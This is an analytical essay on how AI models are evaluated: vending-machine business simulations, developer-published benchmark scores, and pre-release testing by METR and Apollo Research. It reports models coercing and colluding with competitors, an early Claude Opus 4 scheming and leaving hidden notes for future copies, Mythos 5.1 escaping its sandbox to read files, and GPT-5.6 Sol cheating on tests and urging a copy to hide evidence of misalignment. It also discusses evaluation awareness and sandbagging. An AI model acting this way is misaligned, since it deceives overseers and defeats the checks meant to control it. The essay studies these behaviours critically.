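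An explicit prohibition would probably help. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce people reduced the worst behaviour in every model. But someone who wants an aggressive agent won't include that instruction. Petersson expects many people to write aggressive prompts, and he isn't convinced that models should act badly just because a user tells them to.

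Petersson also discusses the objection that nobody is hurt in a simulation. We don't worry when a person kills someone in a video game, because people can tell a game from real life, but he wouldn't bet on models being able to do the same. The effect of the simulation prompt suggests that models may behave better when they think real people are involved, but also that a model could behave worse in a real business if it mistakenly believed it was simulated.

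### From free software to Anthropic's system cards

Andon Labs was working with Anthropic before Vending-Bench existed. The founders built evaluations they thought would be useful, put them on a server and let Anthropic use them for free. Anthropic later decided they were worth paying for. These early evaluations were unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities. Vending-Bench was an independent project, and it got little attention until a post about it by someone outside the company went viral around Easter 2025.

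The founders then proposed a real version to their contacts at Anthropic, who gave them space in the office. The founders adapted the simulation's code in about three days. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment.

The real customers caused problems that the simulation hadn't included. Andon Labs expected Claudius to study sales and choose snacks, but staff mostly asked it on Slack for unusual items, and it tended to agree to whatever they wanted. Andon Labs later added a second agent to act as a strict chief executive and protect profits, but Claudius often talked it into granting discounts.

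Staff also manipulated Claudius when it held a vote on the new executive's name. One person convinced it that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, which added about 164,000 votes. Another persuaded it that the vote was to choose the chief executive, won, and resigned the next day. These early models failed in the office by being too accommodating, which is almost the opposite of how later models behaved in Arena. Anthropic reports that the shop became more successful in a second phase with newer models and better tools.

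The office shop gave Anthropic's researchers a reason to talk to their own models in unfamiliar situations, which Andon Labs' founders consider one of its early selling points. By August 2025, the company had installed seven machines at AI companies and related businesses (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*).

Anthropic then added Vending-Bench to its system cards as a measure of ability. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on Vending-Bench 2 among its capability results. After the misconduct by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also began citing Andon Labs' observations about behaviour. The alignment assessment in the April 2026 Mythos Preview card includes a section on the Arena results.

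In that section, Anthropic calls the results "a valuable primary source of evidence" because it had done little testing of its own with competing agents over long periods. It regrets that it couldn't give Andon Labs the final model. Its other tests found the final version somewhat more considerate of others, and it expected at least a modest improvement in Arena too. That prediction is reasonable, but most of those tests did not combine long runs with several agents, the conditions in which the problem had appeared.

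The clearest sign of a response came with Opus 4.8 in May. Its system card includes Vending-Bench 2 among the capability tests, has a separate section on Andon Labs in the alignment assessment, and reports markedly better honesty when the model works as an agent. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* explains that Anthropic dropped a part of Opus 4.7's training that had taught business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, after finding that it contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour.

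This explanation fits Andon Labs' findings that Opus 4.8 lied less but fell for more scams. In a post that Backlist reproduces, an unnamed author points to the system card's explanation for the lower score and adds that Andon Labs' findings "played a small part". Vending-Bench may therefore have helped change how Anthropic trained a model, but a single unattributed post is weak evidence. Opus 5 set a record two months later, which suggests that the loss of business skill was temporary.

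It is harder to tell from the cards whether the improvement in conduct lasted. The July card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as Anthropic's most aligned on the company's automated audit, but has no section on Vending-Bench or on testing by Andon Labs. TechFeed dates the Arena run with GPT-5.6 Sol to 24 July, the same day as the card, and relays a report that Opus 5 colluded with its competitors.

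## Benchmark scores that developers publish themselves

Few evaluators work as closely with a developer as Andon Labs did with Anthropic. The most common way for developers to use an evaluation requires no contact with its maker. A developer runs an outside benchmark on its new model, or quotes the maker's own result, and publishes the score in an announcement or system card.

When developers announce a model, they choose the benchmarks, the settings and the rival models themselves. By contrast, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a definition in which a benchmark is "typically chosen by a community of researchers as a shared framework". Suppose two equally good models each win 10 of 20 benchmarks. If one developer publishes only 12 results, including all ten of its model's wins, that model seems far better even though every score is accurate. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in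 June 2026 as state-of-the-art on "nearly all tested benchmarks", and the strength of that claim depended on which benchmarks Anthropic had tested.

The settings used to run a benchmark matter as much as the selection of scores to publish. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* finds that choices at every stage of running a benchmark can change the score, which makes published results hard to compare. According to The Decoder, Epoch rated the harness and the company serving the model as especially influential, and developers rarely disclose such details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, opens with the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the more generous harness rather than its 62.7% in the standard one.

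### What developers chose to highlight in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers named in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release.

These figures make comparison sound harder than it is, because they give a benchmark that appears in one release the same weight as one that appears in all of them. Suppose 100 releases each report the same eight benchmarks, plus two that no other release reports. About 96% of the benchmarks would appear only once, but 80% of the scores would be comparable. Releases in 2025 did share a small core of benchmarks. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed, and the fifteenth most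 popular appeared in 16%.

Developers also disagreed about what the shared tests measure. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but developers presented it as a programming test in only 53.7% of the releases that used it. In other releases they listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers kept using benchmarks that had been criticised. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that test came after that report. Developers also wrote more of the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own models, and more than half dated from 2025.

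None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias. The study left out system cards, where developers usually put such results, so it can't show that they neglected these tests, only what they wanted the public to notice. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a partial exception. It highlights a test OpenAI built to check whether a model facing a difficult task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

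### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 to measure how close AI was to doing research-level mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original, unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each problem has an answer that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

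OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch didn't disclose this until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on it. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. It had promised verbally not to train on them. Some contributors had written problems without knowing who was funding the project. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

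Access to the answers can help a developer even if the developer keeps such a promise. For example, it could compare several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that does best. To address this, Epoch withheld the solutions to 50 problems so that it could check whether a model did worse on those. This check would expose heavy reliance on the known answers but not a slight advantage. If a model's true score is 50% on both sets, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of up to 15 points between its scores on the 50 withheld problems and on 250 others.

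Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's December figure came from a different version of the model using much more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems since then, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. But anyone who expected the released model to match the announcement would have greatly overestimated its score.

In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, and withheld 20 of them from OpenAI. The best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" a revised version of Tier 4 with a score of 98%. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) gives a more exact figure of 97.6%. The rise from 5% to 97.6% is about 6.6 in log-odds, close to what the faster pace in the 50-task forecast would give over the same period.

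OpenAI's access probably explains little of that rise. If Epoch ran each problem once, a score of 97.6% means the model failed one of 41 or 42 problems. A model that had only memorised the problems OpenAI could see would score far lower, provided the revised tier still contains the withheld ones. The Decoder also reported in June that Claude Fable 5, whose developer has no known access to the answers, beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's hardest problems. The funding arrangement is therefore not a good reason to doubt that models can now solve these problems, although it was a good reason to doubt the o3 result at the time.

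### The Virology Capabilities Test in system cards

A FrontierMath score advertises a model's ability. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in the laboratory, is a possible warning. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared how three developers reported this and other chemical and biological tests in spring 2025:

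| Model | Format of the virology test | Expert score given | Confidence interval given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Choose one correct answer | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Identify every correct answer | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Choose one correct answer | No | Yes |

The format made a large difference to OpenAI's result. When the models had to choose a single answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in the harder format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A gap of that size on 322 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The easier version may already have been saturated, which would have hidden an improvement in the skill the test was meant to measure. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one. But readers couldn't have learned from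 OpenAI's report that the format affected the score.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the six tests that Google reported. Gemini beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison on the virology test favors Gemini because the experts took the test in its harder format.

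None of the three reports gives concrete conditions that would have overturned the developer's conclusions about what its model could do, so a reader can't tell what virology score, if any, would have led to a different decision. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, after concluding from many kinds of evidence, not a single benchmark, that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk.

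OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes the role of each test easier to see. Its contents list separates evaluations "used to assess" whether a model has reached a given level of biological risk from "additional informational assessments". Only tests in the first group are formally part of the decision, so an outside evaluator who finds their benchmark in a card should check which group it is in.

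#### Measuring the reports against a standard

Reed and colleagues judged the reports against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. One of those colleagues, Tegan McCaslin, also led the work on the checklist. Under STREAM, a report should include the number of items, an example question, how the grader works, what the developer did to elicit the model's best performance, and how people did on the same test, among other details. Two of the three analysts usually rated each evaluation separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object before finalising the ratings.

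For 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary, at least one report met the requirement at least partly, but no single evaluation came close to meeting that many. OpenAI's account of one laboratory-protocol test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best-documented evaluation in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met five of 19. No report met the other seven criteria, which included providing example questions and full details of elicitation.

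Developers could fix some of these omissions in minutes. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether it required recalling facts or planning. Even one redacted example would have helped. Omitting elicitation details is more serious, because a low score is reassuring only if the developer tried hard to get the model's best performance.

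All three reports predate STREAM, so they show what developers did before they had its checklist. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so typical reporting in spring 2025 was probably worse.

Developers' model cards are hard to compare. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words in all. They found that developers often test different things, and that when two cards share a benchmark, the version, tools or reasoning effort may differ.

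### A number that can block a release

xAI went further than most developers by making an outside benchmark part of its rules for release. MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests whether a model says things that it doesn't believe. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model a factual question neutrally, several times and in different ways, to find out what it believes.
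2. Put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. It might, for example, be writing on behalf of a company whose product has a known fault.
3. Compare the two answers, and count a lie if the second contradicts the first.

A model that is simply mistaken gives the same wrong answer twice, so it isn't counted as lying. The test therefore measures honesty separately from knowledge, unlike the older TruthfulQA.

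In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI made a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK a condition for deployment. A score of 50% or more would break this rule, but the limit is very lenient, since a model could lie in 49 of every 100 such situations and still pass. According to their model cards, Grok 4 had a rate of 43%, and Grok 4.1, released that November, had a rate of 49% with reasoning turned on. The increase did not stop the release. On a test of about 1,000 items, a result of 49% is also too close to 50% to establish which side of the limit the true rate is on.

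xAI ran the test and could rewrite the rule. It might also have trained a later model on situations like those in MASK, which would lower the score without necessarily making the model more honest elsewhere. Even so, anyone can check a published score against a published limit. The virology results in the three 2025 reports allowed no such check.

### How Claude Opus 4.5 exposed a fault in τ²-bench

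Developers sometimes discover that a benchmark they use is wrong. In τ²-bench, from the software company Sierra, a model acts as a customer service agent who must help a simulated customer while following a written policy. In one scenario, an airline passenger wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the expected response is to refuse.

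The policy bans flight changes in basic economy, but it lets passengers upgrade their cabin, and the ban doesn't apply to the higher class. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore offered to upgrade the passenger first and then change the flights. Both steps followed the rules as written, but the benchmark marked the answer as a failure.

Anthropic described the case in its November 2025 announcement and in the system card. The announcement's comparison table gave scores for the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench but not for the airline part. Anthropic also acknowledged that finding a way around an intended restriction could count as reward hacking in other settings. That concern is fair here too, because the airline might have left the gap by mistake, and an employee who noticed it might ask a manager before using it.

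Whichever view is right, the gap has the same effect as a wrong answer key. A model that notices the gap loses a mark that a less observant model keeps, so someone reading only the scores would conclude that the first model was worse at following policy. The evaluator can discover this error only by reading the transcripts, and developers read more transcripts of their own models than anyone else does.

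Developers have an obvious motive to report such a fault when it lowers their scores, and much less when it raises them. Their corrections are useful to evaluators, but the faults they report may not be representative of all the faults.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and independent results

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table comparing the model on 14 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and two earlier Anthropic models. Fable 5.2 leads on nearly all of them, but the table has scores for Gemini on only seven benchmarks and for OpenAI's models on only 11.

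The page does include two benchmarks on which Fable 5.2 lost. Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Claude Opus 5.5 had an Elo rating of 1,800 to Fable's 1,785. A 15-point gap means that Opus should beat Fable about 52% of the time, so the two are practically level.

In the two cybersecurity rows and the protein design row, the scores in the Fable 5.2 column belong to Mythos 5.2, the version without Fable's strongest safeguards. Ordinary customers won't get those results, because Fable's safeguards send many such queries to weaker models. On one of the cybersecurity tests, each developer's score also comes from its own set of tasks, so Anthropic's 76.3% and OpenAI's 61% aren't directly comparable. Anthropic discloses these caveats on the page, but someone who copies the scores into another table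 will probably leave them out.

Independent results support the main claim. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also gives figures that Anthropic's page leaves out:

| | Anthropic's product page | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A fifth less per token than for Fable 5.1, at $8 per million for input and $40 for output | $26.54 per task, the highest of 73 models |
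| Speed | An optional mode that is up to 2.5 times faster | 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of about 13 |

Both accounts of the cost are accurate, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, because the price per token is a poor guide to the bill if the model uses far more tokens. Artificial Analysis, which had helped Anthropic evaluate the previous version, Fable 5.1, before its release, found that it also cost more per task than its predecessor, by 20%, despite a 75% cut in one of the token prices, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026).

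OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days after Fable 5.2, scored 62 on the index to Fable's 65 and cost about $4 per task, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra also beat Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the tests in Anthropic's table. Anthropic could not have included these results on 9 November, but they show how quickly a claim to lead can become outdated.

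The page also leaves out GDPval-AA, another test of office work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the few official benchmarks on which Opus 5.5 still led. The omission may be innocent, since Artificial Analysis had dropped the test from its index two weeks earlier.

#### Refusals and guesses

Safeguards complicate independent scores as well. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the first Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam when outsiders tested it. Fable ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions in its place, but its standing dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The size of the effect varied by test. On the Vals Index, a set of tests from the company Vals AI, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only about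 a point. Artificial Analysis' result for Fable 5.2 also includes answers from a fallback model, so it describes the product customers buy rather than the ability of one model.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, is also missing from Anthropic's table. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 private questions and scores accuracy separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those where it admitted that it didn't know.

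Suppose a model takes a test of 3,000 questions. It answers 60% correctly, guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, and leaves the others unanswered, which makes 708 wrong answers. A second model answers only 45% correctly but guesses wrong on just 4% of the rest, which makes 66. The first model answers more questions correctly, but the second is much safer to rely on when nobody will check the answer.

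Artificial Analysis made this test itself and has had to update it to keep it useful. In October 2026, it removed saturated and public questions, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explained when it launched the current index.

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, so Anthropic passed up a first place by leaving it out. The model's hallucination rate could be less flattering. In Artificial Analysis' October tests, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though Fable 5.2 may do better than Opus. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also had a high rate, 59% in November.

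The overall index barely reflects Astra's 59% hallucination rate. Non-hallucination makes up 5% of the total, so cutting that rate to 4% would add only 2.75 points, slightly less than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2. Customers who need a model to admit when it doesn't know something have to look up the hallucination rate separately.

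## Outside evaluators who test models before release

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research run their own tests on a model before its release, so they can find failures before customers encounter them. The developer usually includes a summary of their findings in the system card. It has less control over these tests than over an outside benchmark it runs itself, where it controls the settings and decides whether to publish the score. But evaluators still need the developer's permission to test the model, and the developer often has some control over what they publish.

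### From agreement to system card

The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that METR (2026) published in September went through six steps:

1. METR and Anthropic agreed on an unpaid assessment of how the model might affect AI research and development (AI R&D).
2. Anthropic gave METR access to the model through its API, the interface that other software uses to reach it, for ten business days.
3. METR ran the model on five tasks.
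4. METR drafted a summary of its findings.
5. Anthropic reviewed the draft and had the chance to edit it.
6. METR signed off on the final text, and Anthropic published it in the system card on the day of release.

Ten business days is a tight limit because METR's full time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. An evaluator who finds a broken tool or a suspicious success in the second week has little time to rerun anything.

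Evaluators may also get more than one version of a model. Anthropic provides versions with and without harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The version without this training is better for measuring ability, while the other is better for seeing how the product will behave. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to using Codex as the harness.

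Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, but says outside findings contribute to its risk judgments and launch decisions.

Evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports dating back to 2023. Developers took part in 12 of them, and the other three covered downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen models.

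### Four Claude models in five months

METR tested four Claude models that Anthropic released between June and November 2026:

| Model | Release | METR's own tests | Main published finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task | Progress roughly on trend, but no upper limit on the model's ability |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, Sunlight and a test of conceptual argumentation | Consistent with Anthropic's rating of AI R&D risk as low |
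| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Five tasks, including the speedrun and conceptual argumentation | Consistent with Anthropic's judgment that the model is far from replacing its researchers |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Mainly the speedrun | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers |

The wording for the two September models is Anthropic's.

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR couldn't set an upper limit with these tasks and said it would need more hard tasks that were ready to run.

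METR learned from Mythos 5's failures that the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On the open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

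#### A smaller set of tasks

METR got more information for its next assessment, which covered Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who works on assessing AI R&D (METR, 2026). It added a few tests of its own.

Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a public competition. Entrants modify the code that trains a small language model so that the model reaches a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. The result is a single number that anyone can check, and it can usually be improved. However, past entries are public, so a model may have learned many of the best techniques during its training.

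In Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests conceptual reasoning with arguments that people have rated. These tasks call for something closer to the judgment that research requires, but it is harder to establish what a good answer is.

The 212 benchmark scores cover far more than METR could test in ten days. But when an evaluator relies on a developer's scores, any faults in how the developer ran the tests also affect the evaluator's conclusions. METR can learn things from the interview and questionnaire that no outside test can reveal, though it has to trust the answers or find another way to check them.

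For Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. API access can help answer the first question. The second is about the company's past work, so METR would need internal evidence.

#### How Anthropic summarised the findings

In the executive summaries of both September cards, Anthropic described the outside findings as "consistent" with its own conclusions. This is accurate, but a test result can be consistent with a conclusion without strongly supporting it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold. If a short test gives a reassuring result for 95% of models below the threshold and 70% of those above it, a reassuring result lowers the chance only to about 8%. If instead only 10% of the models above the threshold get a reassuring result,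 the chance falls to about 1%.

METR also said that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions testing by METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, and in the next sentence praises the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment audit. A reader could easily assume that METR tested alignment too.

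METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 came from testing an early version of the model. METR made its observations by 23 September, the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and almost seven weeks before the release of Mythos 5.2. By the time Anthropic published the summary, METR had finished a much deeper assessment of AI R&D at the company, and it refers readers to that assessment for its broader view. METR was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

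Outside testers can also report incidents that have little to do with a score. While testing Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and included it in the model's card. An evaluator who looked only at final answers could have missed it.

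### Which weaknesses persisted

The best evidence on whether the weaknesses seen in June persisted comes from a different field, biology. For the Mythos 5.2 card, teams of experts used the model on difficult biology problems. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model, like its predecessors, made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged the relative importance of technical details. METR had seen a similar problem in June, when Mythos 5 prioritised the wrong information.

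Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken them 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Poor judgment persisted while the amount of work a model could do rose quickly, which fits Queen and Zou's finding that faults of judgment tend to outlast gaps in skill.

The problem probably also predates Mythos 5. According to an online summary titled *METR*, METR found in April that Mythos Preview had rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than METR's own report on Mythos 5.

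It is less clear whether newer models still misread nuanced instructions. Anthropic's behavioural audit found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but a model that obeys explicit constraints can still misread nuanced instructions.

METR's new tasks only partly targeted the earlier failures. Sunlight probably comes closest, because an agent doing open-ended research has to decide what to measure and which evidence matters. LMCA tests a related kind of judgment. The speedrun's rules specify the measure in advance, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one. The speedrun was METR's main test evidence that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement, and METR limited that conclusion to tasks with checkable answers. The clearest improvement was therefore not in the weaknesses METR had seen in June.

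To isolate the misreading of instructions, an evaluator could write a narrow test of 40 short tasks, each with a qualification that changes the correct answer, such as "report the best run, leaving out any that used the test data for tuning". A second version of each task would spell out which runs to exclude. If a model gets 38 of the explicit versions right but only 24 of the originals, most of its failures on the originals come from misreading the instruction. To test the other weakness, the evaluator could give the model a research question and several possible measures of success, only one of which answers the question.

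### Apollo Research and deceptive models

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or hide what they can do. In May 2025, Anthropic published Apollo's findings on an early version of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card. The model schemed and deceived so often in situations where deception would help it achieve its goal that Apollo advised against deploying that version inside or outside the company. It tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

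In a response published with the findings, Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault it said it had since addressed. Many of Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and Apollo acknowledged that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

The explanation is plausible, and running the same scenarios on the final model would be the most direct way to check it. An evaluator who tests an early version can warn the developer while there is time to retrain the model, but can't vouch for the released version. Andon Labs' work on Mythos Preview had the same limitation.

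#### What evaluation awareness did to the GPT-5.5 result

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, using some samples that gave the model a reason to do badly and comparison samples that did not. The model's behaviour showed no sign of underperformance. But reviewers found signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to do badly, and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI has published both findings.

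The model showed signs of suspecting a test only when it had a reason to underperform, so the reason itself probably made the situation look artificial. This means the model was most likely to suspect a test in the condition meant to reveal misbehaviour.

If a model underperformed in none of 100 samples that gave it a reason to, its true rate of underperformance in such samples could be as high as about 3%. Counting only the 48 samples without clear signs that the model detected the test raises this limit to about 6%. The limit may be higher still, since a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Apollo's result is useful evidence against frequent sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but weak evidence about a model that underperforms only when it assigns a very low probability to being tested.

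### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how misbehaviour was interpreted. METR ran Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

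Sol's estimated time horizon varied enormously with the treatment of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate for Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, while for GPT-5.4 the two differed by a factor of about two. METR considered none of Sol's figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI R&D.

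METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and told METR about them. This suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems, such as a model that systematically seeks power. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

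This argument is only partly convincing. The reported incidents show that OpenAI's monitoring catches some misbehaviour, but not how much it misses. Given METR's warning, a falling rate could mean either better behaviour or better concealment. METR says the usual pre-release evaluations can't tell these apart, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Control over the published findings

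METR accepts no payment for this work, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. Working without pay removes one reason to please developers, but METR still needs their cooperation to test their next models early.

The developer's rights over the text vary more than the payment does. METR had the least information to protect in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which used only the company's internal report. It had far more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These are the terms for METR's recent work:

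| Work | Developer's rights | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally block risk conclusions that relied on non-public information | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, September to November | Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text | METR signed off on all three |
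| Review of Anthropic's misalignment analysis, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and only minor changes |
| Assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR's agreement with OpenAI was less restrictive in practice than its written terms. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not decide what METR could conclude. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

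METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 on similar terms, under a non-disclosure agreement and with the same requirement for OpenAI's approval. After the GPT-5 evaluation in August 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions were details of a checklist about OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

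A veto is harder for outsiders to judge than a redaction because they may never learn that the vetoed review existed. The absence of known vetoes therefore doesn't show that developers never veto reviews. METR's right to disclose redactions in the November assessment was an improvement because readers knew that evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it.

#### The redacted assessment

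Anthropic described its redactions in November as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, since detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor copy the methods. But it creates a problem for outside assessments in general, because the more access an evaluator has, the more of its best evidence will be confidential. The October review needed no redactions partly because its authors had seen much less.

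METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can check METR's reasoning only where the evidence is public and have to rely on its judgment for the rest.

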